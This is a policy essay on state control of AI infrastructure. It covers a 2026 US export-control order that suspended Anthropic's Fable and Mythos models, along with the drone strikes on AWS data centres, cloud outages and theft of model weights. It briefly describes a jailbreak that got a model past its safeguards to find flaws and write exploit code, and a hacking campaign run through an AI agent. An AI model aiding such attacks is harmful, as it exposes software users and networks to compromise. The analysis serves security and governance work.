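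Court orders and election results take effect only because officials, soldiers and police officers carry them out. If AI replaces many of those people, whether the orders and results are carried out will depend on whom the AI obeys. Davidson and colleagues therefore want safeguards in place before AI can substantially help a coup. They advise against a single centralised AI project unless other risks make it necessary, and they recommend designing any such project so that no one can use it to seize power.

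## What a state can do with AI infrastructure under its law

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic was about the terms on which the government could buy AI. American officials also have some power over who else may use it, including people in other countries. They can act through four legal routes: the location of the machines, the nationality of the company that runs them, the origin of the chips and software, and access to a running service.

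### Machines, companies and chips

A government's power is most direct over machines in its own territory. Its officials can tax a data centre, search it, seize the equipment or order the operator to switch it off. About 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States, so the US government has these powers over most of the world's AI machines, including those that foreign customers rent. International law also lets a state claim authority over conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home, as Richardson and colleagues explain, but its officers usually need foreign help to enforce that authority.

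A state cannot use this power on copies of a model that have already left the country, and officers who seize encrypted disks may be unable to read them. Closing a building also cuts off every customer who uses it, so it is a poor way to stop one of them.

A state has some influence over computers in other countries if its own companies run them. In 2018, after Microsoft had refused to give American investigators emails stored in Ireland, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires companies under American jurisdiction to produce data they possess or control, wherever the servers are. For AI, this could include customers' prompts, or model weights that a developer keeps in a rented data centre. Sanctions can also apply to what a company does abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services.

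American authorities can't always get the data they demand. A provider can't decrypt files if only the customer has the key, and an operator without American ties can ignore the demand. The host country may also forbid the company to hand over the data, in which case the company has to break one country's law or the other's.

American export controls continue to apply after goods leave the country. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, they cover American products, foreign products with more than a small share of American content, and some foreign products made directly with American technology. A Malaysian company may therefore need an American licence to resell an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan.

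The November 2026 rule can also require a licence for chips already running abroad, as in the Nairobi example. According to WilmerHale, an operator is liable even if it had no part in importing the chips. An operator already selling "significant" computing to Chinese or other restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days.

The amount of rented computing that triggers the rule is small. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that it equals about 750 H100 chips. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and works at 40% of capacity, 750 of them would take more than ten years to carry out 10²⁶ operations, the amount that an earlier American rule used to mark out the most advanced models:

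10²⁶ ÷ (750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 10.6 years

The rule therefore covers many rentals that are far too small for frontier training. Dividing a large job among several sites doesn't avoid the rule because, according to Holland & Knight, linked data centres count as one. But data centres that only run systems for recommending products or posts are exempt if the exporter reports them. The rule doesn't cover chips that China designs and makes without American technology, and in practice it misses smuggled chips too. If a foreign operator disobeys, American officials can refuse it new chips, but they can't enter its data centres.

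### The June 2026 directive

Many customers use a model by sending requests over the internet to the developer's servers, without ever receiving a chip or the model's weights. A government that can make the developer refuse these requests can cut off users anywhere within hours.

The US government did this for the first time in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, to find and repair weaknesses in software. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software weaknesses and, in one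 case, to write code showing how to exploit the weakness.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The government did not publish it, as Just Security noted, but Bloomberg did four days later. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the main sentence, which required a licence to send either model to any foreign destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere. That term included foreigners in the United States who were not permanent residents, among them some of Anthropic's staff.

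This was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that Nvidia received them as recently as 2025 about selling certain products to China.

Lutnick had demanded licences only for foreigners. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality on the spot, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter did not specify the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally.

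The events in the hours before the letter are less certain, because the government's account comes mostly from unnamed officials. One told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success (*Scoop*, 2026). Another told Politico that officials had begged the company for hours and used export controls as a last resort (quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said publicly that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's published statements don't describe such a request. Both sides may be right about the events, since a company that considered the flaw minor could well have refused to withdraw its main product over it.

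The government had serious grounds for concern. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable was the same model with safeguards, and the company admitted that someone would probably get past all of them eventually. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group had already used Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 to attack about thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. If officials had waited for proof that Fable had helped an attacker, they would have acted too late to prevent that attack.

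Anthropic's tests suggest that this jailbreak was not very dangerous. Weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses. Every model that Anthropic tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code for exploiting one of these weaknesses. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Its tests also covered only what the Amazon report contained, so they could not rule out that a more skilled user would get further. Still, the results make it hard to explain why the government restricted Fable but not the weaker models.

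On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos without a licence. He kept the right to change the list at any time. The public still could not use Fable, so Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, though only for vetted users.

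OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement that day. At the government's request, it released its next models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports this release without naming the company, and Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.6.

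Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power to test them.

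The order alarmed allies and security specialists. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. CEPA, a Washington research institute, wrote that the order had hurt the people who defend computer networks and that Chinese competitors were gaining ground. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis disagreed with those who saw a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe and thought the order might reflect a real security concern or a misguided response to one. The text of the letter supports him, since it made no distinction between a French ministry and a Russian one and gave allies no exemption.

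### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department has authority to control exports, so its power over Fable depended on whether a foreigner who sends a question to a model in America has received an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguished three things officials might be trying to control.

A control on the weights would fit the law best. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States already counts as an export to that person's country. But customers never receive the weights, so this control would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff, and the company might need some of them to repair the flaw.

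Officials could also try to control dangerous answers. The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. That would justify blocking some answers, but to block every foreign user, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, and the two sides disagreed about this.

The letter demanded control over any access to the model, which is the kind of control with the weakest legal support. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the department took the view that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the law to such use. This suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

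Harvard Law Review argues that access to a model should not count as an export of the technology itself just because a foreign competitor can use distillation to copy some of the model's abilities. Distillation means asking a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The article notes that the department does not treat handing a finished program to a foreigner in America as an export, although a skilled programmer can sometimes work back from the program to its source code.

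Lutnick also relied on a regulation about military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, to restrict users in every country. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's abilities gave some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The suit ended after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. An order that lasts 18 days can take effect and expire before a judge rules on it.

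Later changes in the law do not address the issue disputed in June. The November rule covers computing power that foreign customers rent, but does not specify when the government may restrict a model. The Remote Access Security Act had not become law by mid-November. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that no other department had formally reviewed the June letter and that the law did not require such a review. According to S&P Global (2026), he denied that a phone call from a company had prompted the order and said that the government made its own assessments of frontier models.

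The government's review of new models was voluntary, and a congressman asked Kessler how it could make the next company cooperate. Kessler answered that companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. HSF Kramer had asked the same month how voluntary the review really was, and Kessler's answer suggests that a company that refuses it risks having its model's spread limited.

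### The Diffusion Framework of 2025

An earlier American attempt to decide which countries could have advanced AI was much more orderly. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners had the easiest access. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, had almost no access, and all other countries could import only a capped amount of computing power.

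The framework was also the first American rule to control the export of model weights. It applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, which 100,000 H100s could perform in about a month at 40% of capacity. According to Mondaq, the Commerce Department did not believe that any model had yet met the criteria. The rule also covered weights that a foreign company had trained abroad using certain chips or computers subject to American export rules.

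Published weights and closed models trained with less compute than the largest open-weight model were exempt, so each larger open-weight release would have raised the limit for everyone. A company could also adapt an open-weight model and keep the result secret, as long as the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher. The exemptions show that officials saw little point in restricting what anyone could already download.

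Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the framework would keep the most advanced AI from adversaries while partners shared its benefits. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports that foreign organisations could get access to the best American models and large chip clusters if they agreed to safety and security measures. The main industry association feared the framework would break up supply chains and discourage the use of American technology. Some allies objected to their place in the middle tier. Poland, a NATO member, is not among the favoured countries listed in Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025).

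In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the framework and would not enforce it, but only the November 2026 rule formally repealed it, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The control on weights was still in the regulations during the Fable dispute, but the letter did not rely on it. The control would have been little help, because Fable's weights never left Anthropic's servers.

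A foreign government could plan around the framework. It knew its tier, the model size threshold and when the main duties would begin, and it could send comments. In June 2026, by contrast, nobody outside the government and Anthropic had seen the criteria, if there were any. But published criteria do not guarantee equal treatment, as Poland's position shows, and the framework would have restricted most of the world for years rather than weeks.

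### Chokepoint and panopticon effects

Political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman developed the ideas of chokepoint and panopticon effects in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), mainly from the examples of financial messaging and the internet. Banks arrange most international payments through a single messaging service, Swift. A government with power over such a hub can exclude an enemy's banks (the chokepoint effect) or see who is paying whom (the panopticon effect).

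Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs more than a central position in a network to watch others or cut them off. Most of the traffic must pass through a few hubs that users can't easily avoid, the hubs must be within the state's legal reach, and the state must have the laws and agencies to use them. A government with a strong export control office but weak powers to demand data, for example, might be able to cut others off but not watch them.

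AI computing meets the first condition for now. TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips, a handful of American companies own most of the machines, and only a few firms offer frontier models. Leaving these hubs is expensive and slow, but a country that builds its own data centre can use it even if no other country follows. A bank that leaves Swift for a network of its own, by contrast, has nobody to pay until other banks join.

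The United States has unusually strong legal reach over AI because the main AI developers, cloud companies and chip designers are American. Swift, the financial messaging network, is Belgian, so Washington has needed European cooperation or the threat of sanctions to influence it. The US government has a legal basis for restricting chip exports, which the Commerce Department has controlled for years, but its legal basis for cutting off users of a service is doubtful.

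How much a state can learn through the panopticon effect depends on which company it questions. A developer that runs its own model can read what customers ask. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks, and investigators with a valid legal order could demand such records. A cloud company that rents out whole machines sees who the customer is and how much computing it uses, but not necessarily what the customer uses it for. A chip designer usually learns very little after it sells the chips.

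The November rule partly fills this gap. An exporter must now find out how the operator of a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control any of them. If the operator refuses to answer, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight. Any operator that wants American chips therefore has a reason to disclose its customers. Officials learn less this way than they would from intercepted messages, since a Chinese buyer can hide behind intermediaries, but the rule covers machines that no American company runs.

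Cutting users off can make them harder to observe. Anthropic discovered the Chinese hacking campaign of 2025 because the hackers were using its service. If it had successfully blocked all Chinese users, the group might have run an open-weight model on its own machines, where no American company could have seen what it was doing. Woodward and Rogoyski add that coercion encourages others to leave, and repeated coercion makes them leave faster.

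### What happened with encryption and GPS

In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export to keep adversaries from communicating secretly. The controls failed because researchers published the methods and programmers shared free software. American companies also complained that they were losing sales, and by 2000 the government had abandoned most of the restrictions.

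This precedent applies well to open-weight models but badly to closed ones. Anyone who had encryption software could copy it and run it on an ordinary computer, whereas a customer of Fable had nothing to copy. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that officials used rules designed for transfers of a particular item to control a service that anyone could call at any time. Applying the rules to a service stretches the legal concept, but makes the control easier to enforce than the one on encryption.

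How much a cut-off achieves then depends on how good the freely available substitutes are. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in July 2026. It did better than the previous best open-weight model on the one test for which they gave both scores, but was still well behind the best closed models:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
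|---|---|---|
| Software weaknesses, out of 41, at which it gained full control of the program | 0 | about 20 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users of those models would have achieved less. A hacker who lost access to the best American model in July could therefore have continued with a weaker one, and so could a defender. Running Kimi K3 takes more than a home computer, because its 2.8 trillion weights, at 2 bytes each, fill the memory of about 70 H100 chips. Chip controls therefore still restrict open-weight models to some extent, though they never restricted encryption.

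The United States kept control of its satellite navigation system, GPS, but lost its monopoly. For years it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. The European Union built its own system, Galileo, China built BeiDou, and Russia revived GLONASS. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars and conclude that even allies build substitutes when one state controls something they all need.

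Countries probably had other motives for building alternatives to GPS besides the fear of being denied access. Satellite navigation guides weapons and supports domestic industry, and Russia already had a system to revive. Frontier AI is also harder to copy than GPS. A navigation system that was good enough in 2020 is still useful today, whereas Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of staying at the frontier of AI multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. Other countries have at least as much reason to build their own frontier AI as they had to build alternatives to GPS, but much less chance of catching up.

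### China's powers over its developers

China's government has the same kinds of power, but over a smaller share of the world's machines. It can search and close data centres on its territory, which has about 10% of the compute added since 2022. Chinese law, like American law, compels companies to answer official requests for data held abroad. In Richardson and colleagues' dataset, Chinese operators ran 8% of the projects outside the United States, or 5% by value, counting those in China itself. Their foreign sites were mostly in African and South Asian countries such as Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh. These figures are probably too low because little information about Chinese projects is public.

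China's control over chips abroad is much weaker, since Huawei makes so few and China needs most of them at home. Its largest influence is over models, because many governments and companies treat Chinese open-weight models as insurance against an American cut-off. Beijing cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded, but it can forbid its developers to publish the next version. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that it might do so if someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests. Users would then keep a working model that fell further behind newer models each year, whereas customers of an American service could lose access in an afternoon but might also regain it in 18 days.

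### One government with power over nearly everyone

People who worry about reckless developers can see an advantage in concentrating AI infrastructure under one state's law. If a safety rule binds every company that could train a dangerous model, no careless competitor can gain by ignoring it, and governments need not negotiate a treaty first. The Diffusion Framework would have used access to American chips and models to spread security standards abroad. In June, the US government got a widely used model withdrawn within hours and secured a better filter within weeks, which would have taken a group of ten equally powerful states longer.

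The same arrangement removes protection against that state's mistakes. Suppose a regulator has an 80% chance of blocking a dangerous model and a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a safe one. If one government controls all the developers, the whole world faces those odds. If three governments each control a developer of similar strength and judge independently, all three block a dangerous model only 51% of the time (0.8³), but they wrongly deprive the world of a safe one only 0.1% of the time (0.1³). Which is better depends on how bad a single dangerous release would be. Control by one government is clearly better for a model that could help kill millions of people, while control by three is clearly better for a model that finds minor software flaws which other models can also find.

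A government may also treat companies unequally. EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that the June order was part of a campaign against Anthropic and had no legitimate security purpose. The defence secretary publicly celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. But the report about the jailbreak came from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and had no obvious reason to harm it, and OpenAI soon had to limit its own release. The evidence for haste and poor procedure is stronger than the evidence for revenge, although the order could have involved both.

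A government may be able to coerce others without issuing an order. Once it has cut off one company's customers, other companies and foreign states have to consider what might provoke it to do so again. A minister whose hospitals use American AI might soften a position on trade or taxes without being threatened. Such influence would be hard to prove, and no source documents a case of it after June, but the French president's warning shows that leaders had begun to think about it.

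Critics of the June order mostly accept that the government needs some power to stop dangerous releases. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that officials resort to blunt measures because they have no trusted way of testing models and no milder remedies. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department publish the technical features that make a model subject to control, using an existing category for new technologies. Anthropic wants a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. His view has some merit where speed matters, since a flaw in a public model may cause harm before officials finish writing a rule.

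Congress could allow for both concerns by letting officials act at once in an emergency but requiring them to publish their reasons within days and persuade a court to extend the order. That would give American companies a remedy. Foreign users, who were most of the people named in the June letter, would still depend on American courts to protect them from such orders.

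## Attack, outage and theft: one location or many

Spreading machines over several sites protects well against some losses from attack, outage and theft but poorly against others, and it can make theft more likely. Some of these losses are harder to reverse than a government order. The commerce secretary withdrew one in June 2026 after 18 days, but a burnt data centre takes much longer to replace, and nobody can take back model weights that a thief has copied.

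### Ten sites and a shared cause

Suppose a country keeps all its AI computing on one site, with a 2% chance of total loss each year. It therefore expects to lose 2% of its computing in an average year. If it builds ten sites instead, each a tenth of the size and each with its own 2% risk, the expected loss is the same:

10 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.02

Spreading computing equally across ten sites instead of one makes losing all of it much less likely, but losing a tenth of it much more likely. If each site has a 2% chance of being lost in a given year and the sites fail independently, the chance of losing all ten that year is 0.02¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁷, while the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

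Splitting computing across ten sites suits a company that runs a model for users, because if it loses one site, it can send that site's customers to the other nine. A training run that needs all ten sites at once becomes more vulnerable, because losing any of them stops the run. The yearly risk of that rises from 2% with one site to 18% with ten. Developers save the weights regularly during training, so they would probably lose only a few days of work, but they would need spare chips to continue.

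Sites rarely fail independently. They may share an electricity grid, a piece of software or a government. Engineers who study nuclear safety use the letter β for the fraction of each site's risk that comes from causes striking every site together. If p is the yearly risk at each of n sites, then

chance of losing all ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

| Shared part of the risk (β) | 1 site | 2 sites | 10 sites |
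|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.04% | practically zero |
| 10% | 2% | 0.23% | 0.20% |
| 50% | 2% | 1.01% | 1.00% |

When half the risk is shared, a second site provides almost all the benefit of adding sites, and the next eight add almost nothing. The owner can then reduce the risk further only by addressing the shared cause, for example by connecting some sites to another grid.

Spreading data centres across one country does not reduce the risk that its government will close them all. If there is a 1% chance each year that the government orders every AI data centre to close, that chance is the same whether the country has one site or a hundred. If the sites are split between two countries whose governments decide independently, each with a 1% chance of ordering closure, the chance that both do so in the same year is 0.01%, although the chance that at least one does is about 2%. If one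 foreign company runs the sites in both countries, its home government could cause both to close.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, divides each of its regions into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres. Customers who keep copies of their data in several zones are well protected against a fire or a broken generator. But the zones of one region usually lie within about 100 kilometres of each other, according to Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, so a war can reach all of them.

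On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit AWS sites in the UAE and Bahrain. AWS at first reported only that "objects" had struck a data centre and caused sparks and fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The next day it confirmed that drones had directly struck two facilities in the UAE and damaged a third, in Bahrain, by landing nearby. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026), AWS said the strikes had damaged buildings and power supplies, and that water used to fight the fires had caused further damage.

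Accounts of the attack disagree about the number of sites, the date and the place. ThaiCERT's *Drone Attacks on AWS Data Centers in the Middle East* (2026) counts three damaged sites in the UAE. According to an internal AWS document that Business Insider obtained and Centrum.cz describes, one site took a direct hit, another had an indirect hit and a small fire, and a third had only local network trouble. ThaiCERT probably counted that third site as damaged. ABP Live's *AWS Data Centres In Bahrain & UAE Hit By Drones* dates the strikes to 3 March, but news of AWS's confirmation was already spreading by then. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* places the UAE sites in Abu Dhabi, but Dubai is more likely because the site codes in the internal document begin with DXB, the code of Dubai's airport.

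The strikes knocked out two of the three AWS zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Some customers had followed the standard advice to keep a copy in a second zone, but both of their zones were down. About 60 AWS services failed, including computer rental, file storage and databases, and some banks also had trouble.

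Recovery took far longer than in an ordinary outage. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS immediately warned of a "prolonged" recovery. At the end of April, AWS still expected repairs to take several more months. By mid-September, it had reported that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region, or to anything customers had kept only in one UAE zone, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). AWS wrote that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

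The Bahrain region survived the first strike but went offline in April, after the conflict disrupted a second zone. AWS had been urging customers to leave since March, and most did so in time. AWS tried every option to recover the remaining customers' data, without success. In *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, Markovic (2026) describes the result as permanent data loss. AWS planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

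Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Tom's Hardware later reported the strike as fact, but Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, noted that nobody had independently verified it. The strike, if it happened, did not cause the outage, which had begun three months earlier.

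The strikes affected only a handful of the Gulf's 233 data centres, according to a research firm cited in Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026). That count dates from 19 March, before Amazon lost its Bahrain region. Careem, a taxi and delivery platform and one of the affected customers, moved its systems to another region overnight and restored its services the next day. A frontier training run could not move like that, because few other places have enough free chips.

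### What insurers and builders did next

War insurance in the Gulf became about twenty times more expensive within weeks. The annual price of a policy that covers $100 million of damage rose from $250,000 to $5 million, the insurance broker Aon told Hoffman (2026), in *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*. That is 5% of the insured sum, while an analyst quoted in Hindustan Times' *Insurance That Covered Terror, Not War, Leaves Companies Rushing for Cover* put the usual price for Gulf property at 6 to 8% of its value.

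The limit on insurance cover was a bigger problem for builders than the price. Before the war a developer could insure one data centre for up to $3 billion, but by April the maximum was about $100 million. The first phase of Stargate UAE, a group of data centres that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi, costs $30 billion, so $100 million would cover about a third of one per cent of it. Ordinary property policies exclude war, and terrorism cover may not help either. A Dubai hotel that caught fire early in the war was insured against terrorism and sabotage but not acts of war. If insurers applied the limit to each building, ten separate sites could get $1 billion of cover, though a careful insurer would treat ten sites in the same war zone partly as one risk.

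The UAE began to redesign its planned 5-gigawatt AI campus, whose first phase is Stargate UAE. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, the later phases will probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were also considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. The redesign was not final in September, and G42, which leads the project, said work was progressing as planned.

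Splitting the campus across several sites would limit the damage from a single drone, but a war with Iran would still endanger every site. Splitting it would also make training harder, as Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* points out. Underground buildings and air defences address the danger of war more directly, but they cost more. Building a data centre underground in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, according to Semafor.

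Most investors stayed. Construction continued on more than $100 billion of large AI projects across the Gulf, with some delays but no general halt, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). For these investors, cheap energy and quick permits evidently still outweighed the danger, though another attack could change that.

### A faulty address and a broken power line

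War is a rare cause of outages. A software fault caused a much larger one in October 2025 without damaging a single machine. It began in the AWS region in northern Virginia, in a service called DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's system for turning names into numerical addresses. AWS's own summary of the event describes the failure step by step:

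1. One program regularly wrote a new list of working addresses for DynamoDB, and three copies of a second program, each in a different zone, put the newest list into use.
2. One of the three copies ran unusually slowly. While it was still handling an old list, another copy installed a newer one and began to delete outdated lists.
3. The slow copy then replaced the new list with its old one.
4. The clean-up deleted the old list, which left DynamoDB without any address.

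AWS engineers restored the address in less than three hours, but services that had failed along with DynamoDB took until the afternoon to recover, about 14 hours after the outage began. AWS had run three copies in separate zones so that one broken copy would not matter. Separating them did not help, because the outage came from the copies interfering with one another. AWS later switched off the two programs worldwide, which suggests that its other regions had the same weakness.

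Northern Virginia has about 13% of the world's reported data centre capacity, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the state legislature's audit commission. Having so many data centres in one area can also endanger the grid that supplies them. On 10 July 2024 a protective device on a high-voltage line there failed, and the voltage dipped several times as automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line. About 60 data centres switched to backup power almost simultaneously, which removed 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid.

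The North American Electric Reliability Corporation investigated and found that engineers had programmed many of the backup systems to disconnect from the grid after three voltage dips within a minute, and to stay disconnected until someone reset them. Each setting was sensible for one building, but the sudden fall in demand left the grid with too much power, and its operators had to act quickly to bring the voltage down. The disturbance affected the buildings in the same way even though they had different owners.

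The cables between data centres can also be a shared weakness, because undamaged sites are of little use to customers who cannot reach them. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, published shortly before the strikes, warned of attacks on Gulf data centres. It also reports that damage to four cables in the Red Sea in 2024 disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East.

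### Who can steal weights, and where

Keeping ten copies of a model's weights at separate sites means the owner can lose nine and still have the model, but it also increases the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one copy. If each site has an independent 2% risk of theft per year, the chance that at least one copy is stolen in a year is about 18%, compared with 2% for a single site.

A model's size gives some protection against remote theft. A closed model as large as Kimi K3, about 5.6 terabytes, would take 12 hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limited the site's outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, copying would take 52 days, which would give guards time to notice. But someone inside the building could carry the same data out on a few small disks, so security also depends on who can enter.

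Insiders are a risk in any country. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying hundreds of confidential files on the company's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese companies. Google's machines were in the United States. A foreign site adds local technicians, guards and contractors, whom the developer may find harder to vet and the host country's intelligence service may find easier to pressure.

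The host government can also use its legal powers over the site and its operator. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that even close allies have their own interests. Encryption protects weights less well while a model is running than when they are stored on a seized disk, because the chips must compute with the unencrypted weights.

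Chip designers have tried to close this gap with "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted outside the processor and lets a customer check remotely that the protection is on. But *TEE.fail* (2025), by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company, showed that someone with physical access could defeat several such systems by attaching a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory. A hostile host that controlled the building would have plenty of time to do this. A developer should therefore not rely on encryption alone in a country whose government it does not trust.

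Moving machines to another location does not remove the risk from hardware suppliers, because different sites often use the same servers and management software. A hidden flaw in one component could expose machines in both Texas and Abu Dhabi.

Guarding a few sites heavily protects model weights from theft better than guarding many lightly. Suppose every site starts with a 20% yearly risk of theft and each $10 million of protection halves it. An owner who spends $50 million on one site reduces the risk to about 0.6%. If the owner divides the same money among five sites, each has a 10% risk, and the chance of at least one theft is 41%. Giving each of the five sites $50 million of protection would cost $250 million and still leave a 3% chance of at least one theft. These numbers are invented, and real protection becomes less effective per dollar as spending rises. *Securing AI Model Weights*,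 a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely watched systems and letting fewer people reach them.

If the same figures described the risk of destruction, the five lightly guarded sites would be safer, because the chance of losing them all would be 0.001%. Backup copies can avoid this conflict between preventing theft and preventing loss. A developer can encrypt the weights, keep a copy at each of five sites and divide the key into five parts, any three of which are enough to decrypt a copy. If each part has an independent 2% risk of theft and another 2% risk of loss, the chance that a thief gets at least three parts is about 0.008%, and so is the chance that the owner loses at least three. This does not protect a model while it is running, because the weights have to be on the chips in usable form.

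### Which work may go abroad

Brookings argues that the United States should decide which frontier AI assets and workloads can be in which countries, and under what conditions, rather than simply whether to allow the infrastructure abroad. The answer would depend on the host country's laws, political alignment and ability to protect the site, and on who owns and operates the machines. Brookings has promised further papers comparing these risks. The table shows one way to apply its criteria.

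| Work at the site | What a thief could gain | What an outage would cost | Possible conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | The newest weights and methods | Weeks or more, if no spare cluster is free | Home or a very close ally; the developer's own staff |
| Research with unreleased models | The same | Slower research | The same |
| Running a released closed model | That model's weights | Little, if other sites have spare chips | Trusted operator; weights removable at short notice |
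| Running an open-weight model | Chips and customers' data | Little | Inventories of chips; checks on customers |

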